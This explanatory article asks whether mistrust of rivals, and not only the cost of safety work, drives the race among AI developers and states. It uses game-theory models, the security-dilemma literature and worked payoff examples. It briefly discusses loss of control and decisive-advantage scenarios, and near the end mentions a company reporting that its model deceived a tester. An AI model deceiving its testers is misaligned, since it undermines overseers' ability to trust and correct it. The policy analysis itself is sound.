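# Mistrust of rivals' safety practices as a cause of AI racing

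## What does it mean to say that mistrust drives an AI race?

An AI race is a competition among companies, or among states, to be first to build very capable AI. The competitors include American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their rivals in China. Many people in the field fear that the competitors are moving too fast to make their systems safe. They usually explain this by saying that safety work takes time and money, so whoever skips it gets ahead. Mistrust is another possible explanation. A developer may hurry because it expects a rival to be careless, or to use a lead to dominate everyone else, and it may do so even if safety work took no extra time or money.

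Suppose two laboratories are building the same powerful system. The first can keep the system safe at no extra expense, and its directors would like to take two years so that regulators and other companies have time to prepare. But they believe the second laboratory ignores safety and will finish in one year. So they finish in ten months, hoping to have a safe system running, and defences built with it, before the rival's system arrives. They hurry because of what they believe about the rival, which may be wrong. They save nothing on safety work and expect no extra profit.

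### The basic terms

A race is a contest in which developers or states go faster than they would choose to if their rivals went slower. A firm that would work at the same speed without competitors is not racing. Each contestant chooses whether to hold back, developing slowly enough for people to check the system's safety, or to hurry, going faster than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing more narrowly, as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.) Their definition fits most real cases, but it makes sacrificing safety a part of every race, which is the point in dispute.

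People can also race when racing does not benefit them. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes go to the checkers winners. Grace doubts that going fast in AI is clearly good even for a selfish developer. If that is right, the fact that companies are hurrying is weak evidence that they have good reason to.

The safety cost is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its AI safe. Researchers often call it the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum that has long discussed AI risk, describes a range of possible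 taxes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, and with the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance. According to the entry, the true value is probably somewhere in between.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why some analysts think a decisive advantage is possible. AI systems could help design better AI systems, which would design still better ones, until one state had a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, before its rivals could respond. Other scholars doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces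 even against a superintelligence, and some analysts think that espionage would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded.

The danger that a rival will gain a decisive advantage gives a cautious developer a reason to hurry, while the danger of losing control of its own AI gives it a reason to slow down. But a disaster caused by a rival would hurt the cautious developer too, so if it expects one, it may decide that it should build advanced AI first.

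### The assumption that safety would be expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the cost explanation an early mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Reducing safety gains a team little when µ is large, because capability decides the contest, but it can decide the contest when µ is small.

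The model also includes a term for hostility, e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e. But the team also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). The teams settle at this level of safety unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case they all choose complete safety.

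With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the formula gives s = ½, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Both teams choose complete safety if enmity is halved, or if enmity stays full but µ is doubled, which halves the advantage of cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised building trust between teams and steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

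Later writers mostly discussed how safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the model's three creators, brought the idea to a wider public in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's discussion of collaboration, describes a "race dynamic" in which every project sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that aligning an AI would take at least 50 percent longer than a project cutting every corner would need, or two years longer, whichever is less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how the pressure spreads. When one company cuts its safety spending, it moves up the expected ranking and the others move down, which gives them a reason to cut too. This can continue until winning is barely worth the trouble. *To regulate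 or not* (2019) represents the disadvantage with two numbers, cost and speed. Safe developers have a cost greater than zero and a speed of 1, while unsafe developers have no cost and a higher speed.

If the burden of safety causes the race, making safety less burdensome should end it. According to LessWrong, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned AI if this burden, the alignment tax, were zero. Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax, persuading developers to accept it and reducing it. The EA Forum describes reducing it as advancing algorithms that people can already align, or making existing algorithms easier to align. On this view, technical research could achieve much of what would otherwise require treaties.

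Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was an early critic of this assumption. Responding to Bostrom's chapter, Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off so directly. Brundage thought customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might become safer and more useful together. Some recent evidence fits that view. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply in 2025 while models grew more capable. It also warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable systems. The scores measure how models behave under audit, not what developers spent to get that behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence that safety costs little.

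### Three reasons to hurry

A developer can race for the rewards of being first. The first company to build a powerful system may gain customers, profit and fame, and the first state may gain wealth or prestige. A developer with this motive has reason to hurry if it knows it has a fast rival, whatever it thinks of that rival's character.

A developer can also hurry because it doubts that a rival is careful. It expects the rival to skip safety checks and thinks the resulting damage would reach everyone. It then sees its own success as a public service, and may feel entitled to take risks it would condemn in others.

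Mistrust can also concern a rival's intent. A developer may fear what a rival would do with a decisive advantage, even while accepting that the rival may be competent and cautious. Enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is closest to this kind of mistrust, because it measures how bad a rival's success would be.

If developers could make AI safe without giving anything up, a developer that races for the rewards would still want them, but it could no longer get ahead by neglecting safety. The effect on a developer that races because it doubts its rival's care is less clear. The rival would have no motive to refuse safety measures, so the doubt should shrink. But the developer would still have little reassurance if it thought the rival did not know the method, would apply it badly or did not take the danger seriously enough to bother.

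If a state fears its rival's aims, learning that safety requires no sacrifice could make it trust the rival's intentions even less. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is a better tool for domination than one that breaks down or rebels, and the rival would be less likely to be set back by such failures.

### Setting the safety cost to zero

One test is to ask whether either side would still have a reason to hurry if safety took no time or money and did not reduce performance. If neither would, the time, money or performance lost to safety was driving the race. If one would, its remaining reason is mistrust or a wish for reward.

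An AI race could do harm even if making systems safe took no extra time or effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid development leaves society less time to adapt. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing for superintelligence could raise the risk of war by making each state fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Two states might race to build perfectly obedient systems and both end up less secure, as in what international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

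The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model fails the test. When µ is large enough that cutting corners gains almost nothing, every team chooses complete safety, however much it hates the others. This happens because teams in the model can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Real developers can also hurry by hiring more people, buying more computers or releasing a system earlier, so precautions that barely slow development might not end a real race.

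In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms directly choose any development speed from 0 to 1. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Once the more advanced firm passes the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that holds back at the safe level develops at speed g instead of full speed, so it gives up very little when g is close to 1.

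Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and that mutual racing cannot last when it is high. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The costs and the risk are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what each firm expects the other to do. In one worked case, with g at one half, a firm with a small lead can slow down and let its rival catch up. If the rival then joins it in holding back, both stay safe for good. If the rival always races, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once, so racing is slightly better.

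Making restraint nearly free does not always remove the equilibrium in which both firms race. If danger rises in proportion to how far the leader has run past the safe level, and rises slowly enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. If danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader passes the safe level, racing stops being an equilibrium once g is close enough to 1. Whether cheap safety can end the race therefore depends on how danger grows with speed, which nobody has measured. The model also only partly supports the mistrust explanation, because its firms care only about profit. They keep racing for fear of losing money to a rival who will not slow down, rather than for fear of domination.

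### What would count as evidence

Mistrust has its own effect, separate from costs and rewards, if a developer behaves differently when only its beliefs about its rival change. An experimenter can change those beliefs while holding costs and rewards fixed, but a company or government almost never can.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. This is evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct. It does not show that mistrust has an effect when safety does not slow development, because unsafe development in the game brought extra speed. A player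 who copies an opponent's unsafe move may also be retaliating or trying to catch up, rather than expecting the opponent to choose the unsafe option again.

Outside the laboratory, mistrust is hard to isolate as a cause because other pressures to speed up change at the same time. When a competitor releases a strong model, a company may come to see that competitor as less careful, but it also loses customers and finds it harder to raise money. Its directors could speed up for any of these reasons and might not know which one led them to do so.

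Companies' own accounts of their motives don't settle whether mistrust drives a race, because companies can benefit from blaming rivals. A firm that describes its competitors as reckless, or a foreign power as menacing, gives a public-spirited reason for doing what its investors already want. It can use the same argument to oppose regulation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that race dynamics lead directly to more lobbying for deregulation. That is one person's opinion, but firms clearly have an incentive to lobby this way. Calls for restraint attract suspicion too. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms.

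The money at stake is large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, reported that shares tied to AI made up roughly 40 percent of the American stock market. It also reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. That phrase could refer to fear of lost revenue, of a reckless competitor or of a hostile state. Better evidence that mistrust drives the race would be a case in which a company slowed down after learning something reassuring about a rival, while its own costs and prospects stayed the same.

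## Why can two rivals that both prefer restraint end up racing?

Two states may both want peace and know that an arms race would leave them worse off, yet each keeps arming because it cannot be sure what the other will do. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, long before anyone applied it to AI. Herz reasoned that where no higher authority protects states from one another, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less safe and gather power too, and none of them gets the security they all wanted.

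The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thinking, Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion that caused the problem. If he was right, urging AI developers to trust one another would do little good.

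The American political scientist Robert Jervis was more hopeful. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked why states manage to live together as often as they do and which circumstances make the dilemma milder or worse.

### How protecting oneself alarms others

One of Jervis's examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a strong navy before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that their own navy already threatened German colonies and trade.

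A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how people can overlook mutual restraint. Britain and Russia were both considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, favoured building because a line would give Britain an advantage if Russia did nothing and would prevent a serious loss if Russia built too. He compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia did, and if both did, but as Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

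The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the treaty creating NATO was aimed only at aggressors. He said any nation that objected should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union would look the same as an aggressive one, because either would object.

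An American lead in AI that is meant to be defensive can look threatening to rivals. Some proposals call for the United States to build superintelligence first, through a government programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Supporters see such a lead as protecting democracy from authoritarian states, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that China and Russia would have good reason to see it as a threat to their survival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

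### Jervis's two conditions, applied to AI

In Jervis's account, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether rivals can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. These two conditions combine to give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe |
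| Rivals can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still succeed | The safest case: aggressors reveal themselves and have little to gain |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the conditions themselves. Before 1914, European governments thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they armed heavily and felt great pressure to strike once war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis concluded that Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

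If AI can give its first owner a decisive advantage, it strongly favors attack over defense, because a state that waits could lose all ability to defend itself. According to Katzke and Futerman, AI would have to increase military power in a sudden leap to give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, the threat that any attacked nuclear power can strike back.

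In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that the second requirement may be very hard to meet. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If a rival built a perfect missile shield, the state could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. An attacker trying to destroy every weapon at once would have to get an enormous number of things right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence, because an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. So if Fearon is right, AI will leave the great powers in the right-hand column of the table.

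But their leaders may not believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability will depend on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. As in 1914, a mistaken belief that the first mover wins everything could be enough to make states hurry.

AI does badly on the second condition. The same chips and often the same models serve hospitals, banks and armies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI's civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that checking an arms agreement would require looking into a country's military and economic secrets. Even safety research is ambiguous, since making an AI more obedient also makes it a better weapon. Jervis noted that fortifications, too, can serve aggression. Hitler built them, and in 1936 the German foreign minister expected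 them to free Germany to act in central Europe.

Katzke and Futerman agree that states probably cannot limit AI in general, but they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out. It would need the largest data centres, which other countries could observe, and the wider economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that verification could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

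### Two games with different answers

The trust dilemma is one of two simple games that game theorists use to describe the choice between holding back and hurrying. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays in place, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit, a poorer but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so nobody has a reason to leave while the others stay. A hunter may still leave for fear that someone else will. Jervis adds that voicing this suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect the suspicious hunter to leave.

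In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by hurrying no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Trust does not help in a single round, because a side that was certain its rival would hold back would still hurry to gain an advantage.

Much public argument about AI assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, summarises and then disputes the usual case, which is that everyone would like to stop, but if "we" don't build AGI then "they" will, and that would be worse. Strictly speaking, this reasoning describes a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because people who reason this way would stop if the others did.

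Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, starting from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. On these assumptions, a state close to building it could provoke a war, because its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. Progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the project succeeded, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power within their own country, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect. Racing while the rival holds back is therefore much worse than joint restraint, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to race.

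Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an example in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both hurry. If only one side hurries, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

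Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman note that a government concerned with survival would build unless it were more than 90% confident in China's restraint. The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to build alone. The earlier one ranks building alone barely above an all-out race, and someone who thinks a careful national project has a 90% chance of success would not accept that ranking.

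### How much trust does restraint need?

An example with invented numbers shows how the safety cost and mistrust work together. Before subtracting the safety cost, each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it hurries alone, 2 if both hurry and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back reduces a side's payoff by the safety cost, c, whatever its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
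| Hold back | 4 − c | 0 − c |
| Hurry | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p − c on average, while hurrying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p − c exceeds 2 + p, which means p must be above (2 + c)/3.

If the cost of safety, c, is 0.7, a developer must be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If safety costs nothing, it must still be more than 67% sure, so lowering the cost reduces the trust that restraint requires but does not remove the need for it. A developer that is 80% sure of its rival would hurry in the first case, where holding back is worth 2.5 and hurrying is worth 2.8, but would hold back in the second, where holding back is worth 3.2. A developer that is only 60% sure would hurry in both cases. Two such developers would each end up with 2 when they could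 have had 4, and each would see the other hurry, which would seem to confirm its doubts.

The safety cost c also determines which game they are playing. When c is above 1, hurrying is better even against a rival that is certain to hold back, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 2, both sides would rather race than hold back together. Technical work that lowered c below 1 could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Further reductions would help only developers that already trusted their rivals a good deal.

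When c is zero, a developer whose rival hurries loses 2 by holding back rather than hurrying, and one whose rival holds back gains 1 by doing the same. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/3. If better defences raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. If they raised it to 2, the threshold would fall to zero, and restraint would require no trust in the rival.

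Jervis considered the cost of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does and need not act on the first ambiguous sign. When Americans debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought that letting the Soviets get the bomb first would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The argument over AI also depends on how dangerous a rival's lead would be. People who believe the leading developer could gain a decisive advantage think that a developer that holds back alone could lose everything.

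### Which assumptions decide the game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. The model varies how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with a safe victory. In the model, a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to its rival.

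Two rival states choosing whether to pause or race can reach four results. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and mistrust has no effect. If both consider it less bad than the rival winning, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues classify this case as a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma lies between these two cases. Both states would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race while it waits. In the last case, the leader pauses and the state behind races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

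Reducing the winner's gain makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, since neither side can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, but they cite open letters from experts and polls of the public, which are limited evidence about the officials who would make the choice. Their model also assumes that safety slows progress, so it does not show how the two states would behave if it did not.

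*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game that comes closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns 2.4 for developing unsafely while the opponent plays safe, and 0.6 for playing safe while the opponent does not. Both earn 2 if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. Unsafe play therefore earns more in any single round whatever the opponent does, and the two players together earn most when both are unsafe. But unsafe play adds to a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint safety is therefore better once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, even though unsafe play still earns more in each round. If developers plan one release at a time, they may act as though no shared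 danger existed.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tried to connect the two games. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares strategies in a single model that includes earnings along the way and beliefs about costs and about how soon AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Companies may be harder to bring into a trust dilemma than states. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI output becomes cheap and human checking stays scarce, a firm gains by deploying unverified systems, because it keeps the profits while society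 bears much of the risk. A firm would have this reason to hurry even if it trusted its competitors completely.

Repeated play can restore trust in a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis observed that when two players expect to keep meeting, each may prefer lasting cooperation to a single gain from cheating, so the game begins to resemble the stag hunt. This is less reassuring if one side expects its next advance to be decisive, because that side would have no later rounds to worry about.

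### When the rival really is aggressive

The main objection to this account is that some rivals do want to dominate. Jervis had earlier described two opposing views of conflict. In the spiral model, two states that want only safety frighten each other into hostility, and the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, an aggressor is testing how much it can get, and concessions encourage it to ask for more. A policy that suits one situation can be disastrous in the other, as Jervis illustrates with Britain in the 1930s. Many British leaders believed that needless hostility had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, and their attempts to conciliate him helped to destroy Europe.

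In the illustration above, an aggressive rival would rather hurry alone than share in restraint, so no amount of reassurance will stop it from hurrying. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is aggressive can be at most 60% confident that it will hold back, and so should hurry even if safety measures require no sacrifice. Katzke and Futerman do not fully answer this objection, because they assume that states mainly seek to survive. That assumption is fair when arguing with people who defend racing as self-protection, as they are, but someone who thinks that China's government wants world domination would reject it.

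Part of their argument still applies to an aggressor. A government that wants to rule others gains nothing from a system that escapes its control or a war that destroys it. An aggressive state may hold back if it thinks either outcome is likely. But it will also be tempted to underestimate the dangers, because it wants the prize more.

Other scholars reply that a state need not choose one model in advance. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model. States can drift into competition without misunderstanding anything, because measures that protect one of them threaten another. The right policy therefore depends on circumstances, and building up arms can sometimes be sensible even for a peaceful state. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that a peaceful state can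 prove its intentions through costly signals, which are steps that an aggressor would find too risky to take. Each step has to be large enough to convince the rival but small enough that the state can survive if the rival takes advantage of it.

Jervis also suggested that states divide a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side risks little at a time and can see whether the other has kept its word. He suggested inspections too, which give warning of cheating even though they cannot guarantee what a government will want in ten years. An AI developer could, for example, open its data centres to outside monitors. An honest developer would lose some privacy by doing this, while a cheating one could lose its whole project. A temporary pause is a weaker signal because a developer can restart quickly and its researchers keep everything they have learned.

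### Would moving faster make rivals safer?

In the collection that Kreps and colleagues published in 2025, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, whereas most of the writers discussed so far see speed as the danger. Governments cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they can count its missiles, because progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period of confusion, as long as governments could see it happening.

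Kreps also thinks that AGI could reduce misunderstanding. Leaders could use it to estimate how a rival would react to a blockade or economic sanctions, and rival governments that ran similar simulations might expect similar results. Kreps accepts that such systems could repeat false assumptions or make errors that leaders believed too readily. A forecast of how a rival will react also does not show what the rival wants, and a government that suspected deception would probably suspect the simulation as well.

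In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is the problem. Fierce competition encourages developers to neglect safety and security, and the consequences grow as the systems become more powerful. Brundage fears that a state might attack first because it believed a rival was weeks away from making its nuclear weapons useless. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out ideas about deterrence, open hotlines and negotiate limits. AI could change the balance between rivals within weeks or months, leaving them less time to correct mistakes.

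Kreps expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the unclear period will be short anyway, there is less to gain by hurrying through it.

Kreps and Brundage are closer on what governments should do. Both want them to track the computing power that AI developers use, and to find ways of checking what rivals are doing without exposing all their secrets. Kreps's case for speed depends on this openness, but Kreps admits that it may be hard to get, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival conceals its own may fall behind. Kreps calls this a prisoner's dilemma and suggests that states open up in small steps that each side can verify. A faster race would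 leave less time for those steps.

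## Why do rivals assume the worst about each other?

Governments and companies rarely have enough evidence to know what a rival is doing, so they have to guess. Worst-case attribution means assuming the most threatening explanation of a rival's conduct when the evidence allows others. People often do this without noticing, because they judge other people's behaviour differently from their own. They may also do it on purpose, because they have concluded that trusting a dangerous rival would be worse than suspecting a harmless one. A director who says "we have to assume they are cutting corners" may be making a mistake or taking a sensible precaution, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

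### How people misread rivals

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) sets out fourteen hypotheses about how leaders misread other states. One is that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than those states are. Jervis thought leaders had wrongly suspected another state of planning a major act against them more often than they had failed to notice a real aggressor. Some officials consider it their job to suspect everyone, and people who know that they threaten nobody find it hard to believe that others fear them.

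An attribution bias is a habit of explaining other people's behaviour differently from one's own. Jervis observed that leaders tend to credit their own influence when another state does something welcome, and to blame that state's aims when it does something unwelcome. A biased AI company might attribute its own decision to delay a release to good character but a competitor's delay to pressure from regulators, so delaying would not improve the competitor's reputation with the company. If the competitor hurried instead, the company would take that as proof of recklessness and overlook the possibility that the competitor was reacting to the company's own speed.

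Leaders also overestimate how united and well organised their rivals are, because they see another government's decisions but not the arguments behind them. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government assumed its own agents were obeying instructions and the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated a rushed product from one team at a competitor as a decision by the whole firm. Jervis developed these ideas in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, which tests psychological findings against historical examples, according to a review in The Cove, an Australian Army publication.

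Experience can make people more likely to see danger. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced students of police administration saw more violence in a set of pictures than beginners did. He adds that nobody can say whether the advanced students saw the pictures accurately. Similarly, looking for dangers in AI systems for a living may make people too suspicious of competitors, or it may help them notice what others miss.

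### When assuming the worst makes sense

Jervis thought leaders should not always try to correct for their suspicion, because one mistake may do far more harm than the other. Suppose a rival is dangerous with probability q. Trusting a dangerous rival does harm T, and taking precautions against a harmless one does harm S. If the precautions work, they are worth taking when q × T is greater than (1 − q) × S, or when q is above S/(S + T). If misplaced trust does 19 times as much harm as misplaced suspicion, the threshold is 5%, so a planner who is 90% sure that the rival is harmless should still take precautions.

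Assuming the worst is harder to justify when the precaution is itself dangerous. A developer that hurries because it fears a careless rival raises the chance of an accident in its own laboratory and may push the rival to hurry too. If misplaced suspicion does half as much harm as misplaced trust, hurrying is justified only when the chance that the rival is careless is above one third, so a planner who is 90% sure the rival is careful should not hurry. Worst-case planning is easiest to defend when the precaution, such as better security or emergency preparation, does little harm if the rival turns out to be harmless.

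Jervis advised leaders to decide in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs, so that a surprise would make them think again. This also helps to separate bias from deliberate caution. Someone who assumes the worst on purpose can say how likely it is, what would lower that estimate and what the drawbacks of the precaution are. A biased observer explains reassuring evidence away, for example by dismissing a competitor's published safety tests as public relations, but would also take a failure to publish as a sign that the competitor has something to hide.

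Jervis also thought leaders should be wary when several beliefs with no logical connection all favour the same policy. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought that giving the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also tended to think that the Soviets would back down if Finland refused. An AI executive might believe that competitors are careless, that hurrying adds little risk and that hurrying is good for business. All three beliefs could be true, but the executive should check each one separately.

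A suspicion that turns out to be correct may still have been a product of bias. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into the view he already held, just as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's view happened to be right. Even historians, who know how events turned out, struggle to identify misperceptions and work out their effects, a difficulty Levy (1983) discusses in *Misperception and the Causes of War*.

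### Why a developer's care is hard to see

Competitors cannot see much of an AI developer's safety work. The developer decides which dangers to test for, how long to test, what to do about a bad result and which behaviour to reward in training. It may also use unreleased models internally. Competitors can try the finished product, but a careless developer that got lucky may also release a product that behaves well.

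A developer's silence about its safety tests is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful developers also have reasons to keep quiet. One that discovers how its model could help someone make a weapon may keep the details secret so that nobody can copy them. A developer that never tested for this risk also has nothing to publish. Suppose 80% of careless developers and 60% of careful ones publish nothing about a certain test. If a competitor publishes nothing, an observer who initially thought it equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the chance of carelessness only from 50% to 57%. But someone who already distrusts the competitor may treat its silence as proof of carelessness.

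Bad news about a company's safety is ambiguous too. When a company reports that its model deceived a tester, competitors can conclude either that the company builds unsafe models or that it looks for problems and admits them. Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook such ambiguity, failing to see that evidence consistent with their own theory may also be consistent with another.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

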